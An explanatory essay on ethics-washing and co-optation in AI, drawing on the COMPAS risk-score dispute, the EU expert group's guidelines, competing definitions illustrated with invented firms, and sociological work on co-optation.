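# Ethics-washing in AI, and how demands for equity become narrow technical fixes

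## What people ask for when they ask for fair AI

Ethics-washing means signalling a commitment to ethics without doing enough to match it. The charge became common in the late 2010s, when companies and governments were issuing dozens of statements about ethical artificial intelligence (AI), partly in response to fears that automated systems treated people unjustly. A related process, co-optation, means taking up a movement's people or language without granting what the movement asked for. Judging either charge requires knowing what the complainants wanted, and "make it fair" has stood for several requests that a system's owner can grant or refuse separately. These requests are easiest to tell apart in the long argument over one scoring tool in American criminal justice.

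### How past records become a score

A predictive system starts from records of people whose later behaviour is already known. Each record holds facts from the time of arrest, such as age and earlier convictions, and an outcome, usually whether police arrested that person again within two years. A statistical procedure works out how closely each fact was associated with the outcome and gives it a weight. When police arrest someone new, the software combines that person's facts according to the weights to produce a score. People must still choose the score above which someone counts as risky, and decide whether each person is released, given bail or held until trial.

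Northpointe (now equivant), the vendor of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), built the tool around a 137-item questionnaire that draws on an interview and the criminal file. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the items concern a person's needs, such as treatment, and play no part in the risk score. The scale for violent reoffending has five inputs: history of violence, history of noncompliance, problems with work or education, current age, and age at first arrest. The software converts the raw total into a rank from 1 to 10 against a comparison population, according to Severson's (2026) *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft study of a jail that still uses the tool. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The vendor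 has published which variables enter each scale but keeps the weights secret.

A COMPAS score of 8 places someone in the eighth tenth of the comparison population, counting up from the least risky. It does not mean that the person has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. As the Wisconsin Supreme Court explained in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), COMPAS compares an individual with a group of similar people and does not predict how likely that particular individual is to reoffend.

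### What ProPublica found in Broward County

In 2008 the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had a crowded jail. Instead of building another, it bought COMPAS, hoping to identify defendants whom judges could safely release before trial. Nearly everyone arrested in the county then received a COMPAS score soon after booking. Reporters at ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They selected the 11,757 who were awaiting trial and looked up what happened to them afterwards.

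ProPublica's 2016 article *Machine Bias* opens with two arrests. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, and a friend had picked up a child's unlocked bicycle and scooter, worth $80 in total, and dropped them when the child's mother shouted. Borden's only prior offences were juvenile misdemeanours. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Borden's risk score was 8 and Prater's was 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

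Race is not among the 137 questions used to produce COMPAS scores, but the scores' errors differed between Black and white defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk". Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had been labelled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, 48 per cent of white defendants and 28 per cent of Black defendants had been labelled low risk.

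Northpointe rejected the analysis in a letter to ProPublica and defended the accuracy of its test. It had something to point to in ProPublica's own figures: of the people with a higher-risk label, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants did reoffend, so the label meant nearly the same thing for both groups. (Where groups differ in how often police rearrest them, an imperfect score generally cannot equalise both the meaning of the label and the rate of false alarms.)

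The labels' effect on people in Broward is harder to determine. ProPublica found only a slight correlation between higher scores and longer detention before trial, and noted that people with high scores may also be poorer and less able to pay a bond. John Hurley, the judge who oversaw most release hearings, told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. He had raised Borden's bond from the recommended $0 to $1,000, which kept her in jail for two nights. He could not recall the case or whether the score had influenced him.

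### Fairness, equality, equity and structural injustice

Northpointe and ProPublica could both claim to be defending fairness because the word is broad enough to cover both positions. Bygrave (2025) argues in *Fairness as crowd-pleaser* that fairness, at its core, requires people to take due account of every relevant interest, so that none is pursued without regard for the others. Bygrave adds that the idea is vague enough to hide political disagreement, which is much of its appeal to lawmakers.

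Equality, in the sense of identical treatment, is a narrower demand. Broward County used the same questionnaire, weights and cut-offs for everyone. Even with identical treatment, the same label can mean different things for different groups. Among women whom COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5 per cent reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men with the same rating. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

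Equity means treating people so that unequal starting positions do not determine who benefits. Suppose a judge sets the same $1,000 bond for two defendants with the same risk score. The judge has treated them equally, but the one with savings goes home while the other stays in jail and may lose a job. An equitable approach would take into account what each defendant can pay, or not require money at all.

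Structural injustice is disadvantage that comes from the way institutions work together, without any single biased decision. Sade Jones, the friend who was with Borden, had never been arrested before. Afterwards, a McDonald's and a dollar store turned her down for jobs because of her record. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula includes whether a defendant has a job, so if police arrested Jones again, the unemployment that followed her first arrest could raise her score. This could happen even if no officer, manager or programmer treated her differently because of her race. Tim Brennan, a co-creator of COMPAS, told ProPublica that it is difficult to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out lowers accuracy.

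The same thing happens outside the courts. When Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery, it said it based its choices on cost and efficiency, yet white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, suggests that residential segregation and income differences caused the disparity. He argues that how far a company must go to make up for past injustices it did not cause is a question for democratic politics that no formula will settle.

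### Four demands

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, asks whether it would be just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. The debate over the tool mostly overlooked this question. Anyone who hesitates to say yes must want something other than equal numbers, and there are at least three other things they might want.

**Equal error or selection rates.** ProPublica's findings most directly support the demand that Black and white defendants who will not reoffend should face the same risk of a false alarm. In another version, the same share of each group should get the higher-risk label. An engineer can try to meet the demand by changing the data, the weights or the cut-offs. It became the main concern of a research field, which often uses ProPublica's data as a test set (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, *It's COMPASlicated*,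 2021). The demand is serious because a false alarm can deprive someone of their liberty. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues from the COMPAS data that models such as COMPAS worsen a bias already present in the records, and that some corrections avoid the loss of accuracy that critics expect. But a county could also equalise the false alarm rates without releasing anyone, by raising the white rate from 23 per cent to the Black rate of 45 per cent.

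Some people who ask for fair AI want **a different distribution of outcomes**. Their complaint is about who ends up in jail, and the formula is only one of the causes. When Kentucky brought in risk assessment, white defendants gained more than Black defendants. According to research that Narayanan quotes, this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties eased their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones, not because the formula was more biased. No adjustment to the score's error rates would have changed that. People who care about distribution can also disagree over what counts as progress, since some want fewer people behind bars and others want a smaller gap between Black and white people. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, compares more than ten thousand Broward court records from before and after the arrival of COMPAS. Its model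 associates the scores with less confinement for both groups but a wider gap between them. The finding needs some caution, because it concerns sentences, and a Broward official told ProPublica that the county did not use risk scores in sentencing.

**Explanation and appeal.** Paul Zilly stole a push lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, and the prosecution and defence agreed on a plea deal that recommended a year in county jail. After seeing Zilly's COMPAS risk scores, the judge rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. On appeal, a public defender called the software's designer, Brennan, as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, and the judge cut the term to 18 months. Zilly's challenge worked because someone who knew the tool came to court and answered questions about it.

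Eric Loomis asked to see how the formula behind his COMPAS scores worked. A Wisconsin judge had cited his high scores among the reasons for refusing him probation, although the report containing them warned that they were not meant to decide whether anyone goes to prison. Loomis argued that the secret formula denied him due process because he could not test its accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016, reasoning that the score had not determined the sentence because the judge had other grounds for it. The court allowed judges to go on using COMPAS within limits. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reproduces the paragraph setting out one of them, which requires any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to carry a written notice warning judges of the tool's limitations. Narayanan observes that campaigners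 have found it much harder to win meaningful rights of the kind Loomis sought than to get statistical disparities fixed. Appeals require staff to hear them, and institutions often automate decisions to save on staff.

Some people object to detaining anyone based on a prediction of what they might do, however evenly the errors fall, and ask that the system not be used at all. In July 2018 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights published *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*, which announced a joint statement against replacing money bail with risk tools. The coalition also wanted to end money bail. According to the Leadership Conference's *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, it wants courts to release most accused people without using these tools and to detain someone only as a last resort, after a full adversarial hearing. Twenty-seven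 researchers objected in a separate statement, which Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle present in *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, that the tools do not work well enough for this purpose. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had promoted risk tools as a way to empty jails and reduce racial disparities, later changed its position and admitted that it had heard these objections years earlier without fully appreciating them.

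The argument for keeping the tools is that judges do worse without them. Narayanan cites a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which algorithmic predictions cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no rise in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, which grew out of an open letter to the Pretrial Justice Institute, reviews the charges of inaccuracy, racial bias and increased detention and recommends ways to address them so that the tools can serve reform. But the simulation assumes that judges follow the predictions, and the judges in Kentucky did so unevenly. It also leaves open how dangerous people must be to justify jailing them. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers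 that even a short detention does grave harm, and that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to warrant it. If they are right, equal error rates would not fix the main wrong, which is the unjustified detention itself.

### The principles documents of 2016 to 2019

During this argument, many kinds of organisations began publishing principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 such documents, 88 per cent of them published after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country was represented independently.

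Justice or fairness appears in 68 of the 84 documents, second only to transparency. The documents mostly treat it as preventing, monitoring or reducing unwanted bias, which is closest to the demand for equal rates. Some also include a right to challenge decisions or obtain redress, and some mention the distribution of AI's benefits. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 leading guidelines and noticed that the aims they most often share, including accountability, privacy and fairness, are ones for which engineers had built or could build technical fixes. Google, Microsoft and Facebook already offered software for detecting or reducing bias.

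Companies came to call this work responsible AI, and the largest set up teams to do it. According to Narayanan, vendors adopted fairness because it threatened them less than calls for systemic reform did, and they reduced it to vague principles that technical adjustments and self-regulation could satisfy. Hagendorff suspected that industry guidelines also served to persuade legislators that no binding law was necessary. Neither author had direct evidence of what the companies intended, and a document that promises too little may still be sincere. But Jobin and colleagues noted in 2019 that critics were already accusing the private sector of using ethics principles to turn a social problem into a technical one, or to escape regulation altogether.

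## What counts as ethics-washing

By 2018 critics had named this accusation "ethics-washing", after "greenwashing". The biologist Jay Westerveld coined the earlier term in 1986 for hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels to save water, without mentioning what the hotels saved on laundry. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) credits "ethics-washing" to a talk that the internet law scholar Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. People soon gave the word several meanings, so whether a company is guilty of it can depend on which meaning is used.

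### Ethics in place of law

Wagner blamed governments as well as companies. Policymakers agreed that they had to do something about technology but didn't agree on what, and ethics looked easier than regulation. He recalled a conference panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind was at the time caught up in a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, for which she blamed the British government.

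Wagner's other example was the European Commission's plan to base ethics guidelines for AI on the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so he asked why the Commission did not just apply it to digital technology. Nobody can go to court over a breached guideline, and a right restated as an ethical principle starts to look optional. The Commission had threatened stricter rules without saying what would trigger them. Wagner thought companies would probably have to violate the rights often, and in public, before the Commission acted.

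### Metzinger and the missing red lines

The Commission asked the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) to write the guidelines. In slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, one of its members, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, defined ethics-washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation (Metzinger, 2019). Under this definition, even a seminar where everyone spoke honestly would count as ethics-washing if its sponsor's purpose was to delay regulation.

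Metzinger believed he had watched ethics-washing happen. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports his account of the drafting. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning things nobody in Europe should do with AI. After holding workshops, they proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry members then pushed to delete the term "red lines". Neither that term nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text, which uses the words "concerns" and "tensions" for issues that developers should weigh and document.

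The AI HLEG's December 2018 draft included the sentence "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." The final guidelines came out in April 2019. According to Legal Futures, they still list citizen scoring in violation of fundamental rights as a risk, but they call for any such system to be transparent, fair and open to challenge.

It is harder to establish who was responsible and why. Companies supplied 23 of the 52 members, or 26 with the lobbying associations included, and Metzinger counted only four philosophers. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations in the group, also said that industry members played down the risks. She said the head of Digitaleurope, a trade association for technology companies, had worked to remove the red lines. The association's head declined to comment, so the published account comes mainly from people who lost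 the argument. Even in the December draft, the section on "critical concerns" opened with an acknowledgement that the members had not agreed on it.

Academics also pressed for deletions. Metzinger and others had written a passage on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or escape human control. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed, and it was cut to a footnote. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes the same dispute in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The more than 500 people who commented on the draft were as divided over these scenarios as the members were. Smuha adds that the guidelines apply on top of companies' existing legal duties, which partly answers Wagner, and that the group wanted an assessment list of practical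 questions so that signing up would not become an empty public relations exercise.

Metzinger thought the guidelines were the best document of their kind in the world, but also lukewarm and deliberately vague. In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy, and describes the ethics debate as decoration for an investment strategy. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019), who had helped Metzinger draft passages that the group did not use, shares his disappointment.

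The exercise delayed regulation in a small way, because the group also had to advise the Commission on law and investment and stopped that work in November 2018 for fear of finishing the guidelines late. But in June 2019, according to ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, the same group recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals and defining red lines after all. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, welcomed those points but complained that the recommendations as a whole put the rapid spread of AI first. The European Union later passed an AI Act that prohibits some uses outright, and Frank and Klincewicz say in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics* that the group's work partly informed it. Metzinger's definition concerns what people were trying to do, so these events don't refute it, but they show how little we can infer about later results from a definition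 based on purpose.

Floridi published his own list of five malpractices in the same year. "Ethics shopping" is picking whichever principles justify what an organisation already does, though an advisory group to the Commission had used the phrase in 2018 for moving AI work to regions with lower ethical standards. "Ethics bluewashing" is making misleading claims, or taking superficial measures, to look more ethical than one is. "Ethics lobbying" is using ethics to delay or avoid good legislation, which is what Metzinger had in mind. "Ethics dumping" is doing research abroad that would be unacceptable at home and then importing the results. "Ethics shirking" is doing less ethical work wherever it seems to bring less return. Only bluewashing requires giving a false or inflated impression, so someone who calls all five ethics-washing will find far more of it than someone who uses the term only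 for bluewashing.

### Signalling plus something else

In April 2024 the Web of Science, a large index of academic publications, listed only 20 English-language documents with "ethics washing" or a variant in the title, abstract or keywords. Fifteen of them defined the term. Their definitions all fit one pattern, in which ethics-washing combines signalling about ethics with an intention or behaviour that doesn't match the signal.

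An organisation can signal a commitment to ethics by publishing principles, running an advertising campaign or publicising its appointment of an ethicist. Definitions of ethics-washing differ in what they require beyond this signal. Some common definitions depend on the organisation's intention, such as improving its public relations or forestalling regulation. Others depend on its behaviour, such as exaggerating its ethical record or failing to keep its stated commitments.

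Metzinger defines ethics-washing by intention. Vică, Voinea and Uszkai also object to intentions in *The emperor is naked*, where they see "moral diplomacies" competing for political dominance instead of a genuine interest in ethics. They suspect the same of the experts who met in 2021 to draft UNESCO's recommendation on AI. Green's introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action*, a journal issue by Green, McNealy and colleagues (2021), uses a definition based only partly on intention, in which a company adopts the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation but doesn't commit to ethical behaviour. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, instead describes ethics-washing as commercial actors co-opting ethicists and other researchers.

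An argument in Munich in 2019 was about the same difference. The city's Technical University had accepted $7.5 million from Facebook for a centre on AI ethics, and Metzinger said nobody believed the company was sincere. The centre's head, Christoph Lütge, replied that it had no obligation to Facebook. According to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he added that even if one questions a company's motives, "what counts for ethics is the outcome". Lütge had an interest in saying so, but he may still have been right. Even if the two men had agreed on every fact about the gift, they could still have disagreed about whether it was ethics-washing.

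### Four invented firms

Constructed cases show where the definitions part. Imagine four firms that sell software for ranking job applicants.

The first firm's managers promise to test every product for errors that harm one group more than others, and to fix what they find before selling it. Their only motive is to stop a bill that would regulate them. But the engineers they hire are good, the tests catch real faults, and applicants get fairer treatment.

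The managers of the second firm make the same promise and mean it. They give the work to two people with no access to the customers' data, who test the software on made-up applications. The product keeps rejecting qualified candidates, and the firm's website still advertises its fairness.

The third firm's product is worse than either. Its advertising mentions speed and price and nothing else.

The fourth firm requires an ethical review before each release and usually holds one. When a large customer is waiting, it skips the review, and the staff involved tell themselves that this particular product is safe.

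| Firm | Intention-based account | Behaviour-based account | Mixed account (both required) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynical, but the programme works | Ethics-washing | Not ethics-washing | Not ethics-washing |
| Sincere, but the programme fails | Not ethics-washing | Ethics-washing | Not ethics-washing |
| Harmful, but claims nothing | Not ethics-washing | Not ethics-washing | Not ethics-washing |
| Keeps its principles when convenient | Depends on why it made the promise | Depends on how many lapses are too many | Depends on both |

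The harmful firm gets the same verdict in every column because it sends no signal. It treats applicants worst, but ethics-washing is only one kind of wrong. A campaign that targets only ethics-washing therefore gives companies a reason to stop making promises, which makes them harder to hold accountable.

The cynical firm, which runs an ethics programme to defeat a bill, is the strongest case for looking at intentions. The programme will probably close once the bill is dead, and anyone who had asked about motives would have expected this. But motives are hard to establish, because outsiders rarely see the relevant emails and a company has no single motive. The lobbyist who proposed the programme's tests and the engineer who runs them may want opposite things. Part of the worry can instead be treated as a question about conduct. If the firm publicly supports accountability but pays a trade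 association to fight the bill, its lobbying, which leaves records, contradicts its public position.

The hotels Westerveld criticized were rather like the cynical firm. Reusing towels does save water, whatever the manager's motive. The hotels were accused of greenwashing because they didn't disclose that motive and used one small true claim to present a flattering picture of themselves.

Journalists, regulators and researchers can apply a behaviour-based account by comparing what an organisation advertised with what it did, without knowing its managers' motives. The drawback is that a sincere firm that fell short of its claims gets the same label as a fraud. An account that requires both bad motives and a gap between claims and conduct spares the sincere firm, but it also spares a cynical firm that did what it advertised, and the accuser has to prove two things. An account that accepts either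 element would label both firms. The behaviour-based account is the most workable for judging organisations from outside, provided that nobody treats the label as proof of bad faith.

### How much matching is enough

On a behaviour-based account, an organisation is ethics-washing when its conduct is not "sufficiently aligned" with its signals, but the literature does not define "sufficiently". Suppose the fourth firm releases 100 products and reviews 95 of them, but the other five go to its largest customers and rank more applicants than the rest combined. The firm seems well aligned if we count the products reviewed, but much less so if we count the people affected, and the definition does not specify which measure to use.

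Vague promises make the problem worse, because a test of conduct against promises, applied mechanically, is hardest on the firms that promised something definite. Green quotes two principles published by large companies: AI systems should treat all people fairly, and AI should be socially beneficial. Almost any product benefits someone, so a firm can hardly break the second promise. If it had promised to review every release, it would break that promise the first time it missed one.

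Wagner's essay helps counter this because its criteria apply to the commitment as well as the conduct. He sets six minimum conditions for taking an ethical programme seriously. The organisation should involve everyone with a stake early and regularly, provide for independent outside oversight, and make clear how and why it reached its decisions. It should be able to justify the values it selected, and it must not let ethics stand in for fundamental or human rights. It should also explain how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict. A promise to be socially beneficial fails most of these conditions before anyone examines a product. The conditions don't specify how many lapses are too many, and an organisation could meet several of them on paper, for example by consulting people and then ignoring them.

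### Neighbouring terms

AI-washing is overstating one's use of AI. In a survey that Smuha cites, the London investment firm MMC Ventures found no evidence of AI at 40 per cent of the European start-ups classified as AI companies. The survey does not show that the start-ups classified themselves, so the figure does not measure lying, though it is often taken to. Ethics-washing differs from AI-washing in being a claim about how a product's maker behaves rather than about what the product is. A company could do both by advertising a product that contains no AI as "responsible AI".

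"Machinewashing" is close to a synonym for ethics-washing. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab used the term in the *Boston Globe* in 2019 for publicity that creates an illusion of positive change in AI but offers nothing people can verify. Later writers have widened the term to include misleading by omission and covert lobbying. They also argue that machinewashing is harder to detect than greenwashing, because a biased ranking is usually less visible than an oil spill and a software update can change the product overnight.

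Fairwashing is a more technical form of ethics-washing. Suppose a bank's complicated model turns down women more often than men, and a regulator asks how it works. The bank trains many simpler models to imitate the original's decisions. It picks one that agrees with the original most of the time but turns down women and men at similar rates, and presents it as the explanation. The simpler model may describe most individual decisions accurately, but it is misleading because the bank chose it to hide the pattern the regulator was asking about.

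Ordinary failure is the hardest thing to separate from ethics-washing, because on a behaviour-based account a failed programme and a sham one can look identical when the gap is discovered. The firm's later conduct helps to distinguish them. If a sincere firm learns that its tests miss real faults and then repairs them or takes the claim off its website, it has failed and corrected itself. If it keeps the claim up, it is now advertising something it knows to be untrue. An internal report can establish when the firm learned of the problem and what it told customers from then on, without anyone having to guess at the managers' sincerity. A firm that never checks will never learn of a problem, so a long absence of checking should also count against it.

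### When the charge is misused

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, argues that the condemnation of ethics-washing had led to another mistake, which she calls ethics-bashing. This means trivialising ethics and moral philosophy by equating them with things like ethics boards and self-regulation schemes. She attributes it to three misunderstandings: that ethics is a communications strategy used to hide bad conduct, that people must choose between philosophy and political representation and organising, and that moral philosophy is ivory-tower theorising about problems that need practical answers.

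Bietti sees ethics as a way of inquiring into which policies are better, one that does not favour self-regulation or any other scheme. Her point is hard to reject because critics of ethics-washing make moral arguments themselves. Someone who says that a company should submit to binding law, or should not score citizens at all, is making a claim about right and wrong.

The charge can also become impossible to refute. If a company publishes principles, critics can call them empty. If it hires ethicists to apply them, critics can say it is buying respectability. If it lets the ethicists cancel a product, critics can say it is sacrificing a minor product to protect the profitable ones. If it supports regulation, critics can say it wants rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford. Each criticism might be true of a real company, but a critic who would interpret any conduct as ethics-washing learns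 nothing about the company from what it does. Accounts based on intention are especially prone to this problem, because a bad motive is compatible with any conduct. Critics can avoid it by stating beforehand what would count as keeping the promise, such as delaying a profitable release when the company's reviewers object, and then checking whether the company does so.

In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026), the philosopher Edward Harcourt, interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, accepts that ethics-washing is real and compares it to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. He also worries about a related habit, "us-washing", his term for whitewashing ourselves by treating AI as the villain. He compares it to scapegoating, in which a community loads its faults onto an animal and feels purified. As an example, he describes a sign on a railway station's cash register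 that told staff to smile when giving change. He argues that people who turn smiles into a procedure should not be surprised that they went on to build chatbots that commiserate with the bereaved. He includes consumers among these people because they have long wanted to be served that way.

This is a useful caution against treating software as the source of attitudes that people put into it, but it is less useful for assigning responsibility. "We" did not all have the same part in writing the sign. A manager presumably put it up and a clerk had to obey it. In Broward County, the sheriff's office, not the people under arrest, chose the scoring tool. Blaming everyone for a harmful product may benefit the company that profits from it.

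### Is "ethical AI" the wrong category?

Other critics think that complaints about ethics-washing do not go far enough. Luke Munn argued in 2022 that AI ethics principles are useless because they are too contested to apply, they are isolated from how the industry works, and breaking them has no consequences. He also argued that they use up money and attention that could have gone to something better.

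van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, shares part of this diagnosis and draws a milder conclusion. He thinks that ethics built on general principles is easy to abuse, and that people who write lists of principles bear some responsibility for what companies do with them. He recalls a national commission on medical research in the 1970s, whose members had very different moral outlooks. They could usually agree on what to do in a specific case. Their disagreements surfaced when they turned to the reasons. Van Maanen therefore wants ethicists to start from concrete cases and find out who has power in them. That would make ethics harder to reduce to a poster, although a company could presumably choose its cases as carefully as it now chooses its principles.

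In October 2026, researchers in Germany objected to condemning the whole field of AI ethics. The University of Bayreuth's *AI Ethics Under Scrutiny* (2026) summarises their argument that "AI ethics" covers research, teaching, the practical development of systems, and governance, and that each can aim to produce knowledge, spread it or apply it. Guidelines may do little to change products, but that isn't evidence against a university course or an ethics committee. The researchers also argue that legislation cannot replace ethics, because people must first work out which rules they want. This is a good answer to Munn if we read him as condemning all ethical work, but it doesn't answer his narrower claim about principles, which the Bayreuth group partly concedes.

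The Italian philosopher Daniela Tafani makes a more radical objection in *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives* (2022). She argues that those who discuss algorithmic fairness take for granted that machines should make decisions about people, and ask only how to remove the machines' biases. The question of whether to permit a practice becomes one of how to adjust it, and engineers replace legislators. She compares technology companies' funding of ethics research to the tobacco industry's funding of science, and wants law, and probably social conflict, to take over.

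Part of her case rests on the claim that machine learning predicts an individual's behaviour no better than astrology, which is too strong. In ProPublica's Broward County figures, defendants who reoffended were more likely to have been labelled higher-risk than those who did not, so the scores carried some information. Her main argument does not depend on the claim. Frank and Klincewicz point out that a magic eight ball used to identify future criminals would deserve the same ethical scrutiny as a machine learning model, because predicting crime may itself be wrong, whatever tool is used. A more accurate or less biased tool would not satisfy someone who objects to the practice itself, yet a company can sell one honestly. Its conduct would match its signal, so on a behaviour-based account it would not be ethics-washing.

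In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney extend the objection to people who use AI. They describe an "untenable middle ground" held by people who admit that the technology does harm but defend their own careful use of it. They argue that anyone who takes this position ends up making excuses for the companies that sell AI. They advise separating the technologies grouped together as AI. Optical character recognition, which turns images of text into editable text, has served journalists and researchers for years, and people who value it need not defend chatbots as well. They also suggest that users ask what need they are trying to meet and whether something else could meet it.

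Bender and Muldowney's list of six problems has a weakness. Several items describe how opponents argue, such as getting defensive, policing tone or accusing critics of hypocrisy. Anyone who objects to the article therefore risks being treated as an example of these problems, much as a company's defence against a charge of ethics-washing can be taken as further evidence of it. They do say that not everyone argues this way. Their position is also closer to a case-by-case ethics than the title suggests, since they find some tools acceptable when the tools are considered separately.

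Bender and Muldowney still disagree with Bietti about what happens when critics join in. Bietti trusts that people can use moral inquiry to question a practice from within, while Bender and Muldowney think a critic who agrees to discuss its responsible use has already helped the companies.

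## How a demand for justice is taken over

Bender and Muldowney suspect that critics help a company by joining its discussion. Sociologists have studied this danger since the 1940s and call it co-optation. Some used the term to mean absorbing critics into an organisation, and others used it for an outcome in which a movement wins recognition and nothing else.

### Recognition without results

The American sociologist Philip Selznick took up the term "co-optation" in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. He defined it as absorbing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence". The federal government had created the Authority in 1933 to build dams, control floods and improve farming in a poor part of the South, where local interests could have obstructed it.

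He thought this could happen openly or quietly. Ordinary farmers joined local associations that helped run the Authority's programmes, so they shared responsibility for its decisions but had little power over them. The region's agricultural colleges and its main farm lobby got real power because they were strong enough to harm the Authority. They mostly served better-off farmers, and the Authority ended up siding with them against other federal agencies. So co-optation can change the absorbing organisation, though in this case the change suited people who already had influence.

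William Gamson studied the challengers in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which follows 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945. According to Giugni's *The outcomes of social movements* (1994), Gamson judged each group's success by whether its opponents came to accept it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages during the challenge or its aftermath. Combining the two answers gives four possible outcomes.

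| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents accept the group** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Opponents do not accept the group** | Preemption | Collapse |

A campaign group has been co-opted if it gets a seat on a company's advisory board but the company does not change what it sells. Preemption is when the company withdraws the product the group opposes but refuses to meet its members.

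The evidence for Gamson's scheme is less clear-cut than the scheme itself. Giugni notes that Gamson hardly used the four outcomes in his own analysis, which mostly treats acceptance and advantages separately. Critics also complained that he did not distinguish a group's actual achievements from its perceived ones. This is a serious problem in applying the scheme to complaints about AI, because a group with several demands may have won one and lost the rest.

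Gamson's table also records only how a challenge ended. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005) follows the community mediation movement in the United States over 25 years. Its supporters began in the late 1970s to offer an alternative to courts that they found expensive, slow and unresponsive. They relied on volunteers and wanted local control over how people settled disputes, and many also cared about social justice. As mediation became an established service, the court system co-opted it to varying degrees. The study divides this process into four stages, each with several steps, and considers the dilemmas that mediators faced. For instance, a volunteer who accepts cases from a judge might reach far more people than one who waits for neighbours to ask for help, but might not notice for years that the judge now decides the purpose of mediation.

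The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò describes a related problem within movements in *Elite Capture* (2022). Researchers on development aid had used that phrase for cases where local elites gained control of money meant for the poor. Táíwò applies it whenever the better-off members of a group steer its resources or attention towards their own interests. He thinks this follows from unequal power and needs no conspiracy. He especially criticises the habit of deferring to whoever in the room belongs to a marginalised group, because the people who get into the room are rarely the worst off. A company that asks a Black software engineer about its face scanner will hear a real concern, quite possibly about whether the scanner works, but it will not hear from a man in jail whom the police found by using one.

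### Sincerity and compromise

Nobody has to lie for this to happen. The engineer wants fewer errors, the campaigner wants to be heard, and the executive may sincerely believe that the company has done what people asked. A company can therefore co-opt a complaint without ethics-washing, for instance by truthfully announcing a lower error rate to people who objected to being scanned at all.

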